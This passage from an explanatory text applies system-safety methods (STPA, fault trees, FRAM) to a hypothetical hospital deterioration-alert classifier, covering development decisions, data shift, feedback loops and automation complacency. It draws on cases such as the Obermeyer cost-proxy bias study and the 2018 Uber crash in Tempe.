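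The analysis showed early on that the programmes and the score have different goals. States adopted the programmes to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the score targets drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. Doctors also have a reason to avoid patients with high scores, because their patients' combined scores reflect on them. A doctor who turns such a patient away may reduce diversion but drive the patient to buy drugs on the street. Jatho and colleagues note that diversion fell and overdose deaths rose as states adopted the programmes. This doesn't show that the score caused any deaths, since illicit fentanyl was spreading in the same years.

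An analysis of face recognition separated losses to individuals, such as a wrongful arrest, from losses to society, such as lower confidence in the courts. It listed 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, many of them decisions by the developers. In one scenario, the system matches a photograph to an innocent person who resembles the offender, a witness mistakenly confirms the match, and a judge issues a warrant. The witness's confirmation seems to be independent evidence, but it is based on the same resemblance that misled the software.

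The two cases show that analysts can treat unfairness or lost privacy as a loss and trace it to particular decisions. They are weaker evidence that STPA uncovers unknown harms. Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already found the drug score's mismatch, though with much more work, and that the failures of face recognition were well known. They had no access to either system and worked from manuals, patents and published research. No second team analysed either system to test their claim that the method is repeatable.

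Their hazard list for face recognition also breaks two of Leveson and Thomas's rules. It includes "operator error", "mislabeled photos" and "false match", which are causes within components rather than states of the whole system, and it is more than twice as long as the recommended maximum of about ten hazards. An analyst who starts with "operator error" as a hazard may not ask what made the error likely.

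They also changed the four types of unsafe control action. Instead of commands that last too long or stop too soon, they considered scores that were too high or too low. This suits a number that appears on a screen for a moment. But a high score may stay on record after the reason for it has gone, and the original type would have prompted the analysts to consider that.

### A controller that nobody can question

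Loss scenarios depend on finding out why the controller's process model was wrong. This is a problem when the controller is the classifier, because an analyst can't find out why it gave a low score by asking, as they could with a nurse who didn't call the response team.

An analyst can do part of this analysis without looking inside the classifier. To find unsafe control actions, the analyst needs to know only which commands the classifier can give and when they would be dangerous. The analyst can also tell from the list of inputs what the classifier's process model can't contain. The classifier receives only vital signs, so it can't take into account that a patient has just had physiotherapy.

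The objection still applies to errors on inputs the classifier does receive. If it gives a low score to a patient whose readings would alarm any nurse, the scenario ends with "for reasons unknown". The analyst can then require more testing, a fixed rule as a backup or a limit on which patients the classifier covers, but can't name the flaw the vendor should repair. Dobbe also warns that process models for AI systems are difficult to formulate, and that the attempt may show that an AI system is the wrong choice for the task.

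### No probabilities

An analyst who uses STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Leveson and Thomas regard this as a strength. They report that engineers on real projects have dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even when reasonable scenarios could lead to them. They also mention an aircraft battery whose maker calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

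Leveson adds that analysts often make the assumptions behind such figures to simplify the mathematics. In one assessment of an offshore oil platform, the analysts assumed that an accident could start in only one of three places: the foundation, the supporting structure or the deck. But the same budget pressure could have led to the use of poor materials in all three.

These are good reasons to distrust particular estimates, but the hospital still has to decide what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they lead to. In the hospital's table, all ten unsafe control actions can lead to L-1, so this ranking leaves them tied. The hospital can easily get some of the missing numbers, for example by counting how often nurses dismiss an alert less than an hour before a patient deteriorates.

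Jatho and colleagues also needed numbers, and they cite tests by the economist Angela Kilby of models similar to the drug score. Among the 1 percent of patients with the highest scores, only 11 percent were true positives, and these true positives were 37 percent of all the patients the score was meant to find. For every 100,000 patients, the system would therefore flag 1,000, 890 of them wrongly, and miss about 190 others it should have flagged. A list of unsafe control actions couldn't have shown how bad the score was. The objection is valid, and the practical answer is to use STPA to find the scenarios and then measure the ones that staff can count.

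### An analysis only as complete as its diagram

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". The four types may cover every way a single command can be unsafe, but the analyst can still miss a controller, command or context. For instance, the hospital's control structure omits whoever decides which patients get an intensive-care bed. That person can delay treatment and affects the labels the classifier learns from.

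Leveson and Thomas reply that an analyst can start with an incomplete diagram and fill in gaps as they appear. This works if something in the diagram points to the gap, such as a nurse who needs information that no channel provides. The analyst might notice that the bed manager is missing when someone asks why the response team kept a patient on the ward, but might never notice. Jatho and colleagues say that the results depend much more on the team's experts than they do in a conventional safety analysis.

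A control structure also leaves out most physical connections. The bow-tie table showed that the alert and the response team's pagers use the same network. In the control structure they are separate arrows, and the analyst will notice the shared network only while writing scenarios about how messages travel. Every method has a similar weakness. An FMEA, for example, misses any part that nobody listed. Drawing up both kinds of description is sensible because they tend to omit different things.

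### The time it takes

Leveson and Thomas, the main advocates of STPA, say that in every comparison it has found more than older methods, in much less time and for much less money. An analyst new to STPA should expect a slower start. Jatho and colleagues had an STPA expert on each of their two teams, which had seven and five people, but still warn that a team can spend considerable time arguing over how detailed the losses, hazards and control loops should be. The hospital's small diagram has 11 commands, which gives 44 combinations of command and type before the analyst considers different contexts.

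The usual remedy is to begin with a rough diagram and add detail only where a hazard requires it. Starting early also helps. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions while a system is still a concept. A hospital that buys a finished product has missed that stage but can still choose the threshold, staffing and blocking rule.

The analyst can also reuse much of the work when the vendor retrains the classifier. The new version gives the same command to the same nurse, so the hazards and the table of unsafe control actions stay valid, and the analyst can concentrate on the scenarios that depend on how the classifier scores patients. The slowness of the analysis is therefore a weak objection to using it on a system that can kill people, though a stronger one for the hospital's monthly staffing report, where an FMEA and a check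 of the figures would probably be enough.

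## Extending the analysis to training, data and later changes

In the hospital's control structure, the vendor's only command is to install a new version of the alert software. Each version takes months of work by people who may never have visited the ward. If the classifier gives a low score to a patient who is plainly getting worse, the cause may be a choice somebody made the year before about old bed records. An analyst who studies only the running alert won't find that choice, because it survives only as a pattern in the classifier's numbers.

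STPA can cover choices made during development if the analyst treats development as a second system that needs control. Jatho and colleagues did this for face recognition by drawing one control structure for development and another for operation, with the algorithm at the bottom of both. In the development structure, the development team is the controller and its decisions are the commands. They divided the team's work into three phases: framing the problem and choosing data, modelling, and deployment with later audits. One unsafe control action they identified is the team's failure to define a measure of success that includes social and ethical effects.

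*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) splits the development team into several controllers. It applies STPA to three AI systems, including a Dutch early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies, with separate diagrams for stages such as data collection, model development and clinical use. Missing feedback between teams was a common cause of problems in all three. Model developers often use a dataset that another group collected at another time, and have no way to send feedback to that group. A diagram with one box for the whole development team can't show this gap.

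### The development control structure

For the hospital alert, the second structure might look like the one below. Its details are invented, as are the hospital examples and figures that follow.

| Controller | Decisions | Feedback it receives | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's product manager | Sets the objective and what the classifier predicts | Sales, complaints | Which patients needed intensive care but got no bed |
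| Data team | Chooses and labels records | Faults that the modelling team reports | How hospital clerks filled in the records |
| Modelling team | Chooses inputs and training method | Accuracy on records kept out of training | Errors for each type of patient |
| Release committee | Approves the evaluation and releases a version | Test report | Results for this hospital's patients |
| Operations team | Monitors the alert and orders retraining | Counts of alerts and transfers | What nurses did after each alert |
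| Hospital managers | Accept or refuse a version, set the threshold | Vendor's release note | Which patients the new version scores differently |

The analyst then looks for unsafe decisions, just as for unsafe control actions on the ward, and states the context that makes each one dangerous.

| | Stage | Unsafe decision | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-1 | Objective | Product manager makes transfer to intensive care the target while beds are short | H-1 |
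| D-2 | Data | Data team accepts a hospital's transfer times without asking when clerks enter them | H-1 |
| D-3 | Evaluation | Release committee approves a version on overall accuracy while equally accurate versions disagree about some patients | H-1 |
| D-4 | Release | Hospital managers keep the old threshold after a new version shifts the scores | H-1, H-3 |
| D-5 | Monitoring | Operations team leaves a version in service after the mix of patients has changed | H-1 |
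| D-6 | Retraining | Operations team retrains on records that the alert itself has altered | H-1 |

### A target that differs from the aim

Under D-1, the shortage of beds distorts the labels, as described earlier. If many of the patients left on the ward have chronic lung disease, the classifier learns that low oxygen with fast breathing is often harmless. Adding more records won't help, because they would contain the same pattern.

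In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented this mechanism in the model mentioned earlier that used spending to identify patients for extra care. The industry estimated that tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. The model used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict total medical costs for the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for an extra-care programme, and doctors considered other patients above the 55th.

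Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

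The model predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year because they had less access to it. Using predicted cost to measure need therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients.

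A developer who tested this model against its own target would have passed it, even after checking each racial group separately. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* goes further, claiming that a conventional validity study would have passed it too. That seems too pessimistic, since Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias through a fairly ordinary comparison of groups. They found it because they compared the scores with illness instead of cost, and a tester who takes the label as the truth has no reason to make that comparison.

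They also trained three new models on the same data, each to predict a different target. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent when the target was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had little warning of how much the choice of target mattered.

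Doctors were a weak second layer of protection. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

With a development control structure, the analyst would have examined the choice of target at the start. The loss is that a very ill patient goes without extra care, and choosing cost as the target is unsafe wherever equally ill people spend different amounts. Jatho and colleagues say that STPA could have revealed early in development that this choice needed a check. Nobody has tested that claim, and it was easier to make in 2023, when the flaw was already known. Cost was also the normal target in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used models by how well they predicted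 it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, but a team that shared the industry's view could have answered yes.

A control structure is more likely to help with the missing feedback. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. The manufacturer already had the evidence, but apparently nobody was responsible for comparing scores with health. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined cost with health reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

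Developers can now do part of this check before training. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that identified the least biased of the same three targets from only 1,024 patients. But someone must first propose a better target for the method to compare. For the hospital alert, the vendor could ask clinicians to judge from several hundred records which patients were getting worse, then compare their answers with the transfers.

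### Data errors that compound

D-2 begins with a habit among clerks at one client hospital of recording transfers late. For example, a patient moves to intensive care at 8 p.m., and a clerk enters the transfer at 9 a.m. the next day. The vendor labels a reading "deteriorating" if a transfer follows within twelve hours. The patient's alarming readings from 7:30 p.m. come thirteen and a half hours before the recorded transfer, so the data team's software labels them "stable".

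Because of this error, the modelling team trains a classifier that gives lower scores to severe evening readings. The test records come from the same hospitals, so these low scores count as correct. The release committee sees good test results, and the hospital uses the classifier's scores to decide how many nurses it needs at night. Sambasivan and colleagues called such chains "data cascades" in 2021, after interviewing people who build AI for high-stakes uses.

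Each team has done its job by its own standards, and the last teams in the chain have little chance of noticing the fault. It is easiest to stop at the start, by asking a clerk how the times get into the record. Rismani and colleagues describe another error at this stage. The data team for the sepsis system picks input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model would then test well but give little early warning, because its predictions would repeat what the doctor already suspected.

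### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Imagine a classifier with only two inputs, the rise in heart rate *H* and the rise in breathing rate *B*, each on a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (severe). It computes

*score = aH + bB*

If heart rate and breathing rise together in all the training records, so that *H* = *B*, every pair of weights with *a* + *b* = 1 gives the same scores. One version may rely entirely on heart rate and another entirely on breathing, and no test on similar records can distinguish them. Suppose the hospital then starts using a drug that halves the rise in heart rate. For a severely ill patient on this drug, the first version gives a score of 0.5 and the second gives 1. With a threshold of 0.7, only the second raises an alert.

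D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed for the random numbers used in training. Models with equal test scores behaved differently on harder tests designed for the intended use. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

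They separate this from cases where the training data reward the wrong rule. For example, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so a model had to use them to get the best possible score. An analyst can tell the two kinds of failure apart by having the vendor train ten versions with different seeds and test them all on patients who take the drug. If all ten fail in the same way, the data or the target is probably at fault. If only some fail, the training records were consistent with more than one rule, and the vendor has to add information, such as records of patients on the drug.

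A release committee that sees only overall accuracy, as in D-3, has no grounds for choosing among the ten. Picking the one that does best on unfamiliar data is better but not safe. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a good result on such data may be accidental.

### One change that alters everything

Suppose the hospital buys new oxygen sensors that read two points higher than the old ones, and the vendor retrains the classifier to allow for this. Because all the inputs contribute to one score, retraining also changes the weight on breathing rate and the scores of patients still on the old sensors. If the new scores run slightly higher and the managers keep the old threshold (D-4), the ward may get 90 alerts a day instead of 66. The response team then has more calls to answer, although no more patients are ill.

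Sculley and colleagues at Google described this entanglement in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything". They treated it as a form of technical debt, the extra work later created by shortcuts that get software working sooner. Another form arises when people use a model's output without the developers' knowledge, as the manager does when she runs the classifier over old records each month to plan staffing. After the update, her report shows a sudden rise in seriously ill patients, and she may move nurses from a ward that needs them. The hospital can reduce both risks by choosing a new threshold for each version and keeping a list of everyone who uses the scores.

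### Data shift

The classifier's error rate can change even if nobody modifies it. The National Academies report gives three causes of data shift. The training data may cover some of the intended conditions poorly. The data may come from a simulation that differs from reality, which would be a risk if the vendor simulated records for patients with heart pumps. Cases that were rare in training may also become common.

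The third cause can raise the miss rate even when no new kind of patient appears. The classifier misses 60 percent of the "quiet" patients described earlier and 10 percent of the others. If the hospital opens a ward where quiet patients are common, and their share of all patients rises from 20 to 40 percent, the overall miss rate rises from 20 to 30 percent (0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30).

Operations teams often look for data shift by comparing current inputs with the training data. This comparison would detect the new oxygen sensors, but it could easily miss the quiet patients, because their readings resemble those of healthy people. To avoid D-5, somebody has to check what happened to a sample of patients who got no alert.

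An automatic detector for unfamiliar patients would also be imperfect. As the National Academies report explains, a neural network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of patient differs in some other feature, the detector may miss the difference. A rule such as "do not score patients unlike those in training" would then fail to exclude that patient.

### Outputs that become training data

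Even when the hospital's nurses check every alert, the alerts can corrupt the classifier's training data. On a typical day, the classifier catches 17 of 20 deteriorating patients. Suppose all 20 would have gone to intensive care without early treatment, but treatment prompted by the alerts keeps 6 of the 17 on the ward. The records for those 6 show bad readings and no transfer, so at the next retraining they become examples of patients who were never in danger (D-6). The classifier then learns to give lower scores to the kind of patients its alerts have helped.

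The vendor's monitoring is misleading for the same reason. Only 14 patients now go to intensive care, and 11 of them had an alert, so the measured catch rate is 79 percent instead of the true 85 percent. The number of alerts that look false rises from 49 to 55. This apparent decline in performance isn't real, and a vendor that responded by retraining the model on these labels would introduce a fault.

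The operations team can't correct this with counts of alerts and transfers alone. It needs to know which patients the staff treated because of an alert, and clinicians then have to judge whether those patients had been getting worse. The cleanest labels would come from withholding alerts for a random group of patients, but that would put those patients in danger.

### Working with a model that nobody can read

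Investigators can find most of these faults without working out how the classifier produces its outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the cost model's bias without interpreting the model because they had its inputs, scores and target, and data on the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get all of these, so restricted access can be a greater obstacle than a model's opacity.

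The first three methods in the table are the types of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

| Method | Use on the hospital alert | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified test | Compare misses for patients with and without lung disease, using clinicians' labels | Whether errors cluster in one group (D-1) |
| Shifted test | Use records from a hospital that supplied no training data | Whether accuracy holds elsewhere (D-5) |
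| Contrastive test | Worsen one reading and check that the score does not fall | Whether a particular change has the expected effect (D-3) |
| Ablation | Retrain without one hospital's records, or without one input | How much the classifier depends on them (D-2) |
| Logs | Store each reading, score, version number and response by a nurse | What the software did, and which records it influenced (D-6) |
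| Limits on inputs and outputs | Refuse to score if a reading is missing; raise an alarm at fixed extremes | That certain outcomes can't occur while the limits work |

An ablation that retrains the classifier only once without one hospital's data proves little, because two training runs on the same records can produce different classifiers. The vendor has to train several versions with that data and several without it, then check whether the difference between the two groups is larger than the differences within each group.

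Interpretability methods, which are meant to show how a model arrives at its outputs, can speed up the search. For a classifier with a few inputs, engineers can estimate how much each reading contributed to a score. If heart rate accounts for nearly all of the score, they know to check how the classifier performs for patients taking drugs that slow the heart. They still need medical knowledge to judge whether relying on heart rate is sensible. In large networks, researchers can link some internal patterns to recognisable concepts, but they can't yet fully explain how the network reaches its outputs. A language model can also write out its reasons, but that text is another output and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

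The National Academies report says that interpretability would need to become more important in verifying learned components, along with estimates of uncertainty and monitoring during use. Kroll and colleagues are more critical and list interpretability among the approaches that push the control of risk down to operators and users. Their complaint would be fair if the vendor added an explanation to each alert and then expected a busy nurse to spot the bad alerts.

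No analysis can remove all uncertainty. For example, five vital signs recorded hourly for six hours make 30 readings. If each reading can take ten levels, there are 10³⁰ possible combinations, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Rismani and colleagues add that developers choose a model's data and design but do not control, and sometimes do not understand, what it learns.

### When to repeat the analysis

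A retrained classifier always needs new tests, but the rest of the analysis may remain valid. How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

- **Only the training records are newer.** Repeat the stress tests, set the threshold again, and check whether the alert has affected the new labels.
- **The target, the inputs, the source of the data or the type of model has changed.** Go through the development decisions again, and rewrite every loss scenario that depends on what the classifier can detect.
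- **The alert has new users, new kinds of patient or new powers, such as reserving beds.** Start again from the losses and hazards, even if the classifier is identical.
- **Monitoring contradicts an assumption in the analysis.** Repeat whatever relied on it, even if nobody has retrained anything.

Before each release, somebody has to decide which of these cases applies. Dobbe and Wolters report that companies generally want to automate as much of the machine-learning lifecycle as they can to deploy models faster. An automatic process can handle the first case if it stops whenever a test fails, but it can't recognise the third, because a change in how a ward uses the alert doesn't show up in the vendor's software.

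For every new version, the vendor should also compare its scores with the old version's, patient by patient. Two versions may each miss 3 of 20 deteriorating patients, and so have the same 85 percent sensitivity, but miss different people. Nurses may have learned which kinds of patients the old version tended to miss and started watching them more closely. After the update, they could still be focusing on those patients instead of the ones the new version misses.

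## Including the people who work with the system

Suppose the nurses keep watching the kinds of patient that the old version of the classifier tended to miss. The new version then misses a patient, who dies. An investigator could record the cause as human error, since a more attentive nurse might have noticed the patient. But nobody had told the nurses that the new version had different weaknesses. The hospital will retrain the nurses if it treats their mistake as the cause, but it will change how it introduces updates if it treats the mistake as a result of that process.

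The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, told the Senate that the large majority of road deaths "can be directly linked to human error". Kroll and colleagues instead presume that people who operate a system generally act in good faith and make the best judgements they can with the information they have. On that presumption, an investigator who finds a bad decision has to work out why it seemed reasonable at the time. Some people are careless, so the presumption can be wrong in a particular case. It is still a good starting point, because a hospital, for example, can change what information its nurses see and how many patients they cover much more easily than it can make them more attentive.

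### How automation changes the operator's job

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operators have to monitor the automation and take over when it can't cope. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention fades within about half an hour. To take over, they need skills they no longer practise and an understanding of what the process has been doing, which takes time to acquire. Operators get less practice as the automation improves, so those who work with the most reliable systems may need the most training.

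Leveson (2020) notes in *Safety III* that many designs and engineering standards still assume operators will notice and correct errors in the equipment and software.

Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants. The lower a system's failure rate, the worse people are at detecting its failures. It makes sense for a busy nurse to check on the patient with an alert before the seven without one, so complacency need not be a character flaw. But she gets no signal when the software misses a patient, so she can't learn how much checking is enough.

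Operators can also misunderstand what the automation is doing even when they pay close attention, as the pilots in Moscow did when they assumed that their thrust reversers had opened. This often happens when one indication can mean several things. On the ward, a quiet handset may mean that every score is low, that the software is blocking alerts after a dismissal, or that the battery is flat. A screen that distinguishes the three would help nurses, but telling them to watch the handset more carefully won't.

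*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these examinations before and 22.4 percent after. This suggests that using AI may make doctors worse at finding growths without it, but the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

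In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues showed 44 doctors a language model's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower, although all the doctors had taken a course on using AI. The trial was small and used written cases, but differences in patients cannot explain the result.

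### Putting the nurses' reliance into the fault tree

In the original fault tree, the classifier misses 20 percent of deteriorating patients and nurses on their rounds independently miss 10 percent, so together they miss 2 percent. Suppose instead that the nurses miss 40 percent of the deteriorating patients for whom no alert arrives. The classifier and nurses together then miss 0.20 × 0.40 = 8 percent. These figures, like the others for the hospital, are invented.

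| | Independent misses | Nurses miss 40% when no alert arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by both the classifier and the rounds | 2% | 8% |
| Late treatments per 1,000 deteriorating patients | 50 | 111 |
| Late treatments if the classifier's misses halve | 41 | 72 |
| Late treatments if the response team's late arrivals halve | 35 | 97 |

The hospital now gains more from improving the classifier than from making the response team more punctual, because the rounds catch fewer of the patients the classifier misses than they did before.

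The nurses' behaviour accounts for only part of this dependence. The "quiet" patients described earlier had already raised the joint misses to 4.4 percent, which means the nurses missed 22 percent of the patients the classifier missed. Any rise from 22 to 40 percent would come from nurses looking less closely now that they have the alert.

If that figure rose above about 48 percent, more deteriorating patients would go unnoticed than before the hospital installed the alert, even though the classifier performs exactly as it did in the original tree. Rounds alone used to miss 10 percent of these patients. The software now sends no alert for 20.8 percent of them, counting alerts lost on the way, and 48 percent of 20.8 percent is about 10 percent.

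To estimate the figure, the hospital has to know how many deteriorating patients had no alert and how many of those the nurses noticed anyway. Ale and Slater call this the denominator problem. Incident reports count failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times people could have failed. Without that number, analysts can greatly overestimate how often human error leads to an accident.

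About 92 such patients would be enough to measure a rate near 40 percent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The classifier misses about four deteriorating patients a day, so it would miss that many in just over three weeks. Finding them is harder because they are among about 935 patients a day who had no alert, so clinicians who picked records at random would have to read about 21,500. They could save time by reading only the records of patients who later had an emergency, but this would leave out most of the patients nurses noticed in time and make the nurses look worse than they are.

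Before switching the alert on, the hospital could also run the software for a month without showing anyone the scores, while the nurses work as usual. Clinicians would then measure how often the nurses miss patients with low scores, and repeat the measurement once the alerts are live. The first result shows how far the same patients are hard for both the nurses and the software to identify. The difference between the two results shows how much the nurses have come to rely on the alert.

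### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg.

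| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
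| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system reported no sensor faults. It failed to predict Herzberg's path because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after consistently classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

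With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car could avoid her only by braking harder than Uber allowed the system to. In such emergencies, the software waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It did not warn the operator during that second. Afterwards, it would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if this could prevent the collision entirely. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown.

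The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Braking at the system's limit 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced this to about 17, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds that assumes the brakes reached that limit at once. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports a police calculation that she was 2.1 feet short of getting clear of the car.

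The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but when a British research centre restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

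The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the crash and lasted five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and start to respond.

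Uber relied on the operator as the last protection but did little to make sure that she could do that job. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two people in each car to one, partly to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed its recordings. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It trained operators to handle pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks but did not prepare the software for them in any equivalent way, although operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely.

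### What an inquiry loses by stopping at the operator

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to address operator complacency as contributing factors. An analysis on the website Visual Expert calls these conclusions "highly surprising", given that the NTSB accepted the research on how badly people monitor automation. The ranking is defensible as a description of that night, because the operator broke a clear rule and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching, but it is less useful for deciding what to fix.

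An inquiry that ended with the operator would have recommended banning phones, but Uber already banned them. In the eleven months up to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking the ban, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The more useful repairs came from looking beyond the operator. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the one-second delay, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also went back to two operators per car and installed a camera system that warns them when they look away for several seconds.

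Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself on a crash it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the car would handle other unexpected situations. But it suggests that better software could have saved her even though the operator was watching television.

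The operator faced the legal consequences. Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

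The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains that automation spreads control over many people and machines, but courts and the public still look for the person at the controls, so they blame the nearest operator for behaviour she had little control over.

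The Tempe crash fits this account only partly. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly to such a danger. But an attentive driver would have had several seconds, so the operator did have some control. Still, Uber could not reasonably expect an operator to stay ready for those seconds, alone and unsupervised, through shift after shift in which the car nearly always drove correctly.

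Suppose the vendor's contract makes nurses responsible for every patient the classifier misses, while hospital managers cut the number of rounds because the ward now has the alert. The nurses would have the authority to perform this duty but neither the time nor the information. The hospital should check that whoever has to perform each duty in the contract has all three.

### Ordinary work in FRAM

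Hollnagel designed FRAM for accidents in which everybody works normally. The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, which are things that people or machines do, and gives each function up to six aspects. For a nurse who answers an alert, they might be:

| Aspect | Meaning | "Answer an alert" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | An alert reaches the handset |
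| Output | What the function produces | A call to the response team, or a dismissal |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The nurse can safely leave her current patient |
| Resource | What it uses | The nurse's time; a charged handset |
| Control | What guides it | The rule that a nurse examines the patient first |
| Time | When it has to happen | Soon enough for treatment to start within 60 minutes |

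The output of one function can provide any of the five remaining aspects of another function. For example, the output of "give medicines" is a nurse who is free to leave, which is a precondition for "answer an alert". The analyst connects the functions in this way, then considers how each output normally varies, for instance by coming late or being imprecise, and follows the effects through the connections.

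The description has to cover work as done, which often differs from work as imagined by the managers and designers who write the rules. To find the differences, the analyst has to watch a shift, not just ask nurses whether they break the rules. Ale and Slater note that workers often don't know how the designers pictured the job and are convinced they are doing it properly.

Ale and Slater recommend finding out why each departure from the rules was convenient. If the departure adds no unacceptable risk, managers should write it into the rules. If nobody can do the work without breaking the rules, managers should rewrite them or stop the work. Leaving unworkable rules in place is dangerous because people who get used to ignoring them may start to ignore important ones too.

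### One night shift

On an ordinary night, the nurses finish giving medicines before the 2:00 readings set off a cluster of alerts. Treatment starts 30 minutes after an alert, as on the quiet day described earlier, well within the 60-minute limit for this illness.

About one night in twenty, the pharmacy delivers the medicines late. Tonight it is late, so the nurses are still giving medicines at 2:00. One of them finishes with her patient before she looks at her handset, because interruptions lead to wrong doses. She therefore sees an alert about a deteriorating patient after 15 minutes instead of 5.

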